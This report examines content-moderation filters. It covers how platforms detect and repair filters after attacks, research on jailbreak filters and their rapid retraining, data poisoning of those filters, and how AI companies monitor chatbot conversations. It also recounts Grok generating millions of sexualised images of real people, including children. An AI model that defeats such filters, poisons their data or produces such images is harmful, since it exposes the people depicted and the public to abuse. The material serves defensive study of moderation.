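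Tubefilter reported that YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to MyJoyOnline, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. By these figures, YouTube restored about 163,000 videos in the second quarter, nearly four times as many as in the first. People appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the number of mistakes among the rest is unknown.

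The choice had benefits. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also limited the damage to innocent users by not issuing strikes, which count towards closing an account, for most videos that it removed without human review. Any plan that includes automatic removal could copy that rule.

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reported that Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, and credited better software. But the software could not make up for missing reviewers on every subject. Over the same period, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, as Gizmodo reported. A lack of reviewers cannot explain the whole decline, because that number had already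 fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019.

Instagram's figures are better evidence because they recovered when reviewers began to return. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that Instagram took 277,400 actions on suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. Actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Facebook was also improving its software at the time, so the reviewers' return may not explain the whole increase.

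Working from home only partly solved the problem. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explained that reviewers could not handle the most graphic material at home, with other people around them, so the company brought a small number back to its offices. A reserve of people working from home has the same limitation.

Facebook also lost two of its checks on the software. It could not always offer appeals, and it did not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content or adult nudity, because it prioritized removing harmful posts. That was understandable in an emergency, but it left the company with less information about its filters when it relied on them most.

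By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more reviewers back, and Neal Mohan acknowledged that the machines had been less precise than people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued in April that the new automation should be temporary. Six years later, it published a post titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

### Meta and TikTok cut back on people

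Meta announced in March 2026 that, over several years, it would introduce the new systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors.

The reported pace was faster. In June, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. According to heise online's summary of that report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the company aimed to replace 90% by the end of the year for certain types of content. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the figure to staff, but the target is for review tasks. A company could automate 90% of its reviews and keep far more than 10% of its reviewers, since the remaining cases are likely to take longer.

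Insiders told the *Financial Times* that the main purpose was to save billions of dollars to help fund Meta's spending on AI. Meta denied this and cited quality. It could have had both motives, since a cheaper system can also be better.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, write that AI systems could improve accuracy, help with languages that moderators cover badly, and spare people from seeing horrific material. They also warn that these systems still struggle with sarcasm and coded language and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

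Meanwhile, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says the cuts included staff on its integrity teams, which work on problems such as hate speech and disinformation.

In November, employees described the effects to *The Guardian*. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one who repeatedly tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Others spoke of "skeleton teams" and of software that removed innocent posts, particularly in languages other than English. Accounts differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré reports that some teams kept two-thirds or half of their staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping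 political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) says that some groups lost half or two-thirds to layoffs.

The same article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. The count depends on which cases the group hears about, and it doesn't show that AI was responsible. Meta rejected claims of political bias, cited its test results and said that users can appeal.

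The employees and the test results may both be right. A model can make fewer mistakes than the average reviewer, but its mistakes can be harder to correct because the person who used to handle them has left.

TikTok has made similar cuts. It said the London layoffs came as it was concentrating its trust and safety work in fewer places and using new technology. Its software already makes nearly all of its EU removals without human review, so TikTok can argue that it needs fewer people for routine decisions. Moving work to another office also preserves some capacity.

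### Is a defeated filter really no worse than none?

Comiter rated the damage from an attack as low because a defeated filter is no worse than no filter, which assumes that nothing else has changed. A company that dismissed moderators because the filter worked well may be worse off than if it had never had a filter.

Suppose users post 1,000 harmful items a day, a working filter catches 800, and each moderator finds eight of the remaining 200 a day.

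| Situation | Caught by filter | Caught by people | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 50 moderators | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Working filter, 10 moderators | 800 | 80 | 120 |
| Defeated filter, 50 moderators | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Defeated filter, 10 moderators | 0 | 80 | 920 |

Comiter's claim holds if the company kept its 50 moderators. If it kept only ten, 320 more harmful items stay up each day of the attack than if the company had never had a filter.

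The filter may still have been a good decision. On a normal day, the company with ten moderators leaves up 480 fewer harmful items than it would with 50 moderators and no filter. It leaves up fewer overall unless the filter is out of action more than 60% of the time. But an item that someone has worked to get past a filter may do much more harm than an ordinary one. If it does ten times as much, the limit falls to 13%, or about 48 days a year. Comiter's argument is therefore a reasonable defence of using filters, but it doesn't justify treating the damage from an attack as low.

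A second automated system could make his claim hold. With ten moderators and a defeated filter, a second model would have to catch 320 of the 1,000 items, or 32%, to return the number still online to 600. That is slightly more than the 30% in the earlier test on old attack clips. If the second model had the same blind spot as the filter, it would catch almost nothing, and the company would need its 50 moderators.

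Rehiring human reviewers would take time. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. The plan covered the whole company, not just moderation. A company can quickly cancel layoffs it hasn't yet made, but once it has laid off a review team, it has lost that team's knowledge of the rules, the languages and the repeat offenders.

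The moderators who stay can also lose skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant supervisors in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes away their routine practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. A moderator who sees only appeals for a year may be slow at judging violent clips on the night of an attack. Companies can reduce this risk by sending moderators a random share of ordinary referrals every week, including some that the model could have handled alone.

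## How is the filter repaired, and when is it safe to return to normal?

Extra moderators and a second model can limit the damage from an attack, but a company needs them until its own filter catches the new content. Repairing the filter starts with the items that people find.

### One clip, from audit to update

One of the violent clips that Wren's analyst found on Saturday night had scored only 0.15. A moderator watches it, removes it and labels it as graphic violence, and a second moderator checks the label. At Wren's pace of 40 items an hour, the two reviews take about three minutes. The moderators also note when in the clip the assault happens and why the clip isn't news or fiction, because engineers will need both details.

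Software then computes the clip's fingerprint in seconds and starts blocking copies. The fingerprint won't match another witness's video of the same assault. If the label is wrong, the software repeats the mistake with every match. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta removed the post because the cartoon had been wrongly added to the company's bank of prohibited images. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and warned that such banks can amplify the effect of a wrong decision.

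Under Ofcom's draft code for illegal content, a service that matches intimate images should review the first match with an unverified fingerprint instead of automatically removing the matched content. It should also delete wrong fingerprints and check the system's accuracy at least every six months. Wren could sensibly do the same for violent content.

Wren can use a similarity search to find clips that are related but not copies. A model turns each video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar videos get similar numbers. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok does this. Moderators or software choose "seed" videos from a new trend, and the system flags or restricts new uploads that are close enough to a seed. TikTok can respond to a trend within a day this way, while updating a classifier takes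 about five days. On three trends, the search found 96% to 100% of the videos, and the classifier found less than 3%.

Wren should expect worse results with only four clips as seeds. In a larger test on 25 trends, TikTok's engineers used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds, at least ten per trend, and about one in six of the 200 top-ranked candidates still did not belong to the trend. The search would also miss violent clips that look nothing like the seeds.

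Wren therefore uses the search in a temporary rule that holds similar uploads for review instead of removing them. If its second-line reviewer is a language model, staff can also add the clips to a library of labelled examples that the model consults before it decides. *Class-RAG*, a Meta paper (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), reports that such additions take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. On a dataset of prompts unlike its training data, the paper's classifier scored 0.229 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. The score rose to 0.791 after the team added 1,691 examples from that dataset and one other to the library.

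A library of examples can also help when the rules change. *Case as Judge* (2026) tested one on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which needed a different label under a new policy. But in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), looking up past examples reduced accuracy on one set of offensive posts from 74.5% to 52.9%, although it helped with posts from Bluesky. Someone should test a temporary rule before switching it on, even outside working hours.

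Finally, the clip goes into the training data for a new version of the filter. This is the slowest step, but the only one that might teach the filter to recognise violent clips that don't resemble the first four.

### How much can a filter learn from a few examples?

Most experiments on rapid repair use filters that screen requests to chatbots. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a filter could learn to block a whole family of attacks from a single example. For each of six families, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on the example, and the researchers retrained the filter on these together with harmless requests.

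Across three chatbots, the repaired filter reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by an average of 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. For every 1,000 familiar attacks that would have succeeded before the repair, about four would still get through, compared with about 64 for unfamiliar variants. The chatbots refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

When the researchers retrained the filter without the generated variations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Text-matching rules also worked well on familiar attacks but deteriorated much more on the variants, so a temporary rule is a poor substitute for retraining.

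Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could recognise successful attacks afterwards, which is often the hard part. They also warned that rapid repair may be inadequate if a single successful attack can cause serious harm.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on one month of requests from 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In another test, they set the filter to wrongly flag only one harmless request in 1,000. Retraining it every week on its own decisions cut its miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, and using human labels instead did no better.

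That would save a lot of labour, but it works only while attacks change gradually. If a filter labels a completely new attack as harmless with high confidence, it will then train on that wrong label.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, used software to detect unusual requests and update the filter on them. The filter reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two small updates, though the slowest case took 38. It kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary requests. But when Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tried this method on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, the software flagged nothing as unusual and so never updated the filter.

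Ming and colleagues provide the best evidence from a working product, a chatbot filter made by the Chinese company Sangfor. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write some 4,000 harmful and innocent examples in about five hours. Checking these takes three hours, and training the filter takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

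| New threat | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 43% | 18% |
| Help with gambling | Repaired | 99% | 1.5% |
| Requests in an unfamiliar style | Original | 97% | 67% |
| Requests in an unfamiliar style | Repaired | 98% | 1.7% |

The original filter caught nearly all the harmful requests in the unfamiliar style, but only because it also blocked most of the innocent ones. It therefore needed innocent examples more than harmful ones. An operator that collected only the harmful requests the filter missed would never have learned this.

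Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, which involved a language that the example-writing models handled badly. Automated repair may therefore be weakest in the languages where companies also have the fewest moderators.

Several days is a safer assumption for Wren than 16 hours. Sangfor's filter handles short exchanges of text, whereas Wren would need thousands of realistic videos, which take people longer to check.

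### Bad labels

Wren's moderators released four in ten of the uploads they held on Saturday night. If engineers rushed to train the new filter on every held upload as an example of violence, 40% of the labels would be wrong. Many of the mislabeled uploads would be news reports, so the filter might learn to block journalism. Engineers should use only clips that a person has judged, and should include the released clips as examples of allowed content.

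Attackers may also tamper with the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulating about 1% of the samples could make a rapidly updated filter miss most attacks or block nearly all innocent requests of a particular kind. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat before the system collects data on it. Wren should also record where every example came from, so that engineers can retrain the filter without suspect ones. They should test the new filter on innocent clips separately for each subject and language, because damage to one small group would hardly change the average.

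### Checks before release

Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new examples, and people take over after a second failure. Because the rule compares each version only with the previous one, small losses could add up over several updates. This didn't happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues studied, but Wren should also compare each new version with the best earlier version.

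A good test score can also be misleading. Suppose half the clips in a test are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of them with 95% precision. This means it also flags 5% of the harmless clips. About 200 of Wren's 200,000 daily uploads are harmful, so each day the filter would catch about 190 harmful clips and flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

Running the new version alongside the live filter would expose this problem without affecting users. The new version scores every upload but takes no action, and people review a random sample of the clips on which the two versions disagree. The sample should include disagreements in both directions, since the new version may miss clips that the old one caught.

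The new version then rolls out gradually, handling 1% of uploads, then 10%, then half, then all of them. If it wrongly removed 1% of innocent uploads, it would remove about 20 innocent clips a day in the first stage, instead of 2,000 at full rollout. But the first stage would include only about two harmful clips a day, too few to show whether the filter now misses fewer of them. Wren needs the earlier tests and the audits to determine that.

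Wren also needs to be able to restore the previous version of the filter. Microsoft did this in May 2025 after finding that a spam model was wrongly flagging email from Gmail accounts, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online*. After an attack, restoring the old filter also brings back its weakness, so Wren should keep the fingerprints and the temporary rule until the new version has proved reliable.

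Restoring the software does not automatically undo the filter's earlier decisions. Microsoft's incident notice *EX1227432* (2026) describes how a rule updated to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing also quarantined legitimate email. The incident lasted seven and a half days. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that, partway through, Microsoft had to fix a problem in the unblocking process before it could release the messages. A company should rehearse releasing held items as well as restoring the old filter.

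### When can the emergency measures end?

If auditors check 30,000 items and find no attack clips, they can be 95% confident that the rate of attack clips is below 0.01%, or fewer than 20 a day at Wren. This is the same 3/*n* calculation they use to detect an attack. Checking 30,000 items takes about 42 shifts.

A "clean" sample must be one with no clips from the attack, not one with no harmful clips at all. At Wren's usual rate of 0.1%, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 harmful clips even without an attack. Auditors should count the attack's clips separately and check that the overall rate has returned to normal.

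If auditors find one clip from the attack, they need to check about 47,000 items in total to support the same limit. They can't keep drawing new samples of 30,000 until one is clean. If they recognise only 45% of the attack's clips, they need about 67,000 clean items instead of 30,000.

Wren can save work by sampling only the part of the site where the attack happened. If new accounts upload 20,000 clips a day, finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 suggests a violation rate below 0.1%, which is again fewer than 20 a day. This takes a tenth of the work, but it doesn't cover older accounts.

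The calculation describes the period the auditors sampled, and an attacker can behave differently afterward. Someone whose clips keep disappearing may stop for a week and return with different ones. The emergency measures may also be keeping the attacker away, in which case a clean audit provides little evidence of how the filter would perform without them. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not adapt to the filter, so their results have a similar limitation.

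A larger sample can't solve this problem, so Wren's stand-down rule has four steps:

1. The new filter passes its release checks, including a test on attack clips that engineers kept out of the training data.
2. Auditors find no attack clips in a sample whose size the plan fixes in advance, spread over at least three days.
3. Staff remove one emergency measure at a time and audit a fresh sample before removing the next.
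4. Extra audits continue for two weeks, and the on-call reviewers remain available.

If auditors find another attack clip, staff restore the last measure they removed and investigate. The waiting periods are planning assumptions. Each day Wren keeps its lower referral threshold, moderators receive about 4,800 extra items, or 120 hours of work. It makes sense to start by removing the measures that most burden innocent users and moderators, unless those measures are also the ones stopping the attack.

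### A second look at emergency decisions

Once the new filter works, Wren should run it on the clips that users uploaded during the attack, about a million between Saturday night and Thursday evening. If the filter flags 0.5% of them, moderators will need 125 hours to review the 5,000 flagged clips. They can start with the ones that are still attracting viewers. Under Ofcom's draft code, a service that introduces fingerprint matching for intimate images should likewise check existing content as well as new uploads.

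A service also needs to search for content it wrongly removed, because many users won't appeal. In the earlier example, a service lowered its threshold and automatically removed 5,050 more items, 4,900 of them innocent. If it recorded which threshold caused each removal, it can find all 5,050 and score them again with the repaired filter.

Suppose the repaired filter clears 4,500 uploads. If people check a random 300 of them and find nothing harmful, the harmful share is probably below 1%, or fewer than 45 uploads. The company could restore all 4,500 that day, or check more first if 45 copies of a killing would be too many. Moderators could review the 550 that the filter didn't clear in about 14 hours.

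The company should tell each affected user that the removal was a mistake and cancel any penalty. It could also recommend restored videos as if they were new, although this won't help much with a week-old video of a fire.

Before restoring anything, staff have to delete any wrong fingerprints, or the software may remove the same posts again. They should also warn other companies that received those fingerprints. After the Colombian cartoon case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to limit how long wrong entries stay in its banks and to publish error rates. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* says the company was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in wrongful matches.

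Moderators can then return to the reports and appeals they postponed, starting with the people who have waited longest for a decision on their own posts. In the post-crisis analysis that Ofcom asks for, Wren includes the number of restored clips and how long their owners waited.

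## What changes when the filter guards a chatbot or an image generator?

When Wren misses a violent clip, it can take the clip down before more people see it. An AI company that misses a dangerous answer can't take it back, because the person who wanted it has already read it. But the company's own system produced that answer, so the company can stop the system from producing more.

Containment is simpler when the filter guards a chatbot or an image generator. The filter can check the user's request before the model starts and the output before the user sees it. If the checks stop working, the company can refuse a whole topic or switch off a feature. Legitimate users lose a tool for a few days, but nobody's existing posts disappear. A developer loses these options once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers.

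Attacks are harder to detect because conversations are private. A stranger may report a harmful post on a social network, but usually only the person who asked a chatbot for harmful content sees it. View counts don't help identify the most harmful answers either, since most answers have one reader, and a single set of usable instructions for a weapon could do more harm than a million insults.

| Part of the plan | What carries over | What changes |
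|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alarms on scores and volume, random audits | Few user reports, but auditors can send the system test requests |
| Priorities | Severity, chance of harm | Views matter little unless the output is public |
| Containment | Thresholds, rate limits, expiry times | The company can refuse a topic or switch off a feature, but fingerprints rarely match new output |
| Human review | Second opinions, breaks, test items | Reviewers mostly judge accounts, after the answer has gone out |
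| Repair | New examples, testing, gradual release | Engineers can also retrain the model to refuse |
| Closing | Audits, a written analysis | The company can't recall answers, and may have to warn someone |

Human review changes the most. Wren can hold a clip for an hour while a moderator checks it, but someone talking to a chatbot expects a reply within seconds.

### What do AI companies monitor, and who reads it?

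In 2025, OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, described two automated checks for content about biological weapons. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology. In those conversations, a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI can also suspend the user's account and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

When OpenAI tested an earlier monitor of this kind for its o3 model in April 2025, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky requests. The company acknowledged that the test left out people who try again after a refusal, so it said it would rely partly on human monitoring. A reviewer who can see the whole account may notice repeated attempts that a filter would miss because it checks one request at a time.

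Anthropic described a similar arrangement when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Classifiers check requests and answers about the most dangerous weapons in real time, and slower monitoring checks for anything the classifiers missed.

OpenAI described its procedure for threats of violence in August 2025. Software sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI also considers the distress that an unnecessary police visit could cause a family.

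The companies publish much less about speed. One exception is Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that it detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Its staff took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. That may be quick for an investigation of about 30 targets, but it would be far too slow for a threat against a school. Such disclosures cover only cases that a company found and chose to publish, so they can't show how many it missed.

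### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned in January 2026. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and the account would post the result publicly, so the harm came from both the image and its exposure to X's audience.

Interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million most likely showed sexualised women.

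The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. Its definition included swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented.

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate doesn't support that minimum, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and CCDH counted sexualised images, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

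The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards, and many users had simply asked for the images. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). But the problem was mainly that a filter was missing, and a plan for responding to attacks is a poor substitute for one.

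Grok's safety team also seems to have been understaffed. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is too few to keep even one person on duty around the clock.

A small audit would have been enough to expose the problem. At the rate CCDH found, a random sample of 600 images had about a 95% chance of including a sexualised image of a child, and five reviewers working at Wren's pace could check that many in three hours. X had noticed the traffic, since its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images.

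Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was under way. But a chatbot's post isn't necessarily a company statement. Conger and colleagues, DW and Taylor Wessing report that the restrictions came later.

| Date | What X restricted | What was still possible |
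|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only users who paid for certain features could get images from Grok's account | Paying users could continue, and so could users of Grok's app and website |
| 14 January | Nobody could have the account edit real people into revealing clothing, and X blocked some image generation by country | The app and website still made sexual images, and reports on 15 January described gaps in the UK, France and Belgium |

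Some reports date the first restriction to 9 January. It greatly reduced the number of images by limiting who could request them, but it did not restrict what those users could request.

X could have switched off image editing on 3 January and reopened it after testing. If the 1.8 million images were spread evenly over the nine days, acting five days earlier would have prevented about a million of them. Some users would presumably have moved to the app or the website, so Comiter's advice to map shared systems also applies. Human review could not have kept up, because Grok's account was posting almost six images a second and checking them all would have required about 2,000 reviewers a day.

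Removal was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain online at its own URL. Staff therefore have to delete the image file as well as the post, and check that the file is gone.

### What the regulators did

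Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the surge, and had restored access by 1 February. Elsewhere, regulators opened investigations.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact, searches the web or produces pornography (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The same model can therefore be subject to different rules depending on where people use it.

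In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited Grok on X from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Outsiders can't test an ordinary content filter this way unless they upload harmful material themselves. But test requests show only how the system answers them, not how often real users make the same requests.

The investigation was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed unrelated gaps in its age checks for pornography, and had made no finding against X. If it finds against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

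Canada acted more quickly, and in June its Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had violated federal privacy law. xAI accepted some of the recommendations, but the title of BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* indicates that the problem continued. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the findings as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse. Reuters found that Grok could still produce sexualised images even after a user said the person had not consented, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated that finding in October.

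The European Commission's investigation was still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle argues that the EU should first enforce its existing law. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none assessed Grok. Her objection is strong, because a company can't plan for the failure of a product it left out of its risk assessment.

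### When should a reviewer call the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, O’Leary wrote, the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". The company contacted the police only after the shooting.

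Other accounts describe more disagreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the user had written about scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police before management decided against it, according to the same article. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. The lawsuit alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended a referral, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a dispute.

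In this case, the software flagged the right account and people read it, but the company's rule for what to do next led only to a ban. Whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting is unknown, since that would have depended on what they did over the following eight months.

Lowering the threshold for referring users to the police would catch more attackers but also send police to more harmless people, which is easy to overlook after an attack. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers three of the ten, along with 20 other people, while a looser rule refers seven, along with 500 others. The looser rule sends the police to 120 more harmless people for each additional attacker. Many would accept that for the chance to prevent a school shooting, but some of those visits would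 frighten people who were writing fiction, and an armed response to someone in distress can end badly.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time before they refer an account, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention rechecking the accounts that reviewers closed under the old rule. A company that changes its threshold should recheck its closed accounts, just as Wren runs its repaired filter on old uploads.

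A ban also prevents the company from seeing what the user is planning. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

US federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. For threats of violence, it generally allows disclosure in an emergency but leaves the decision to the company. The company therefore needs its own rule for what follows when a reviewer or auditor finds something. If Wren ran a chatbot, its rule might look like this:

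| What the reviewer finds | Who decides | Time limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, news or research | Reviewer | One shift | Clear the account and record a false alarm |
| A broken rule but no sign of danger | Reviewer | One day | Warn or ban the user |
| Signs of danger, but no clear target or date | Two specialists, one trained in assessing threats | Four hours | Read more of the account, then refer it or set a date to look again |
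| Someone in immediate danger | Duty manager | 30 minutes | Call the local police |
| The same harmful output in many accounts | Incident commander | One hour | Restrict the feature or switch it off |

A manager who rejects a specialist's recommendation to call the police would have to write down why, and a second senior person would review the decision the same day. Each month, an outside expert would check a sample of the cases Wren did not refer, because the company would otherwise learn about its mistakes only from the news.

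### Should anyone be reading these conversations?

People tell chatbots about illnesses, failing marriages and thoughts they would be ashamed to tell a friend. If they know that an employee might read their words and call the police, some may stop asking for help. Employees can also leak what they read. Since planned attacks are rare, most conversations flagged for review will probably come from people who pose no danger.

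Sampling reduces the intrusion on users' privacy but doesn't remove it. If a company handles 100 million conversations a day and auditors read 3,000 of them at random, any particular conversation has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being read. But if someone has ten conversations a day, the chance that an auditor will read at least one of them over a year is about 10%. Test requests avoid this problem because auditors read only the answers to their own questions.

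**Automated summaries** let staff look for patterns without opening individual chats. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, a language model summarises conversations and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions only of groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, and also to find harmless conversations that had been wrongly flagged, such as some about Dungeons & Dragons.

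The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides anyone acting alone. Clio's summaries could reveal that thousands of people had found the same weakness in a filter, but probably not that one teenager was planning a shooting. A summarising model may also miss what the filter misses.

When someone has to read a conversation, the best response is to control access strictly. The reviewer could start with only the flagged passage, without the user's name, and need a colleague's approval to open the rest. Software would log every access, and the company would delete its copies after a fixed period. But a violent scene may look like fiction until the reviewer sees several days of them, so reviewers need a quick way to get approval, even at night.

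Privacy can also prevent outsiders from checking the reviewers. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. A company has good reason not to hand over conversations whenever a government asks, but without them nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether its reviewers applied a bad rule correctly or misread the conversations. An independent reviewer bound by confidentiality, or a court that keeps the record sealed, could examine the decision without making the conversations public.
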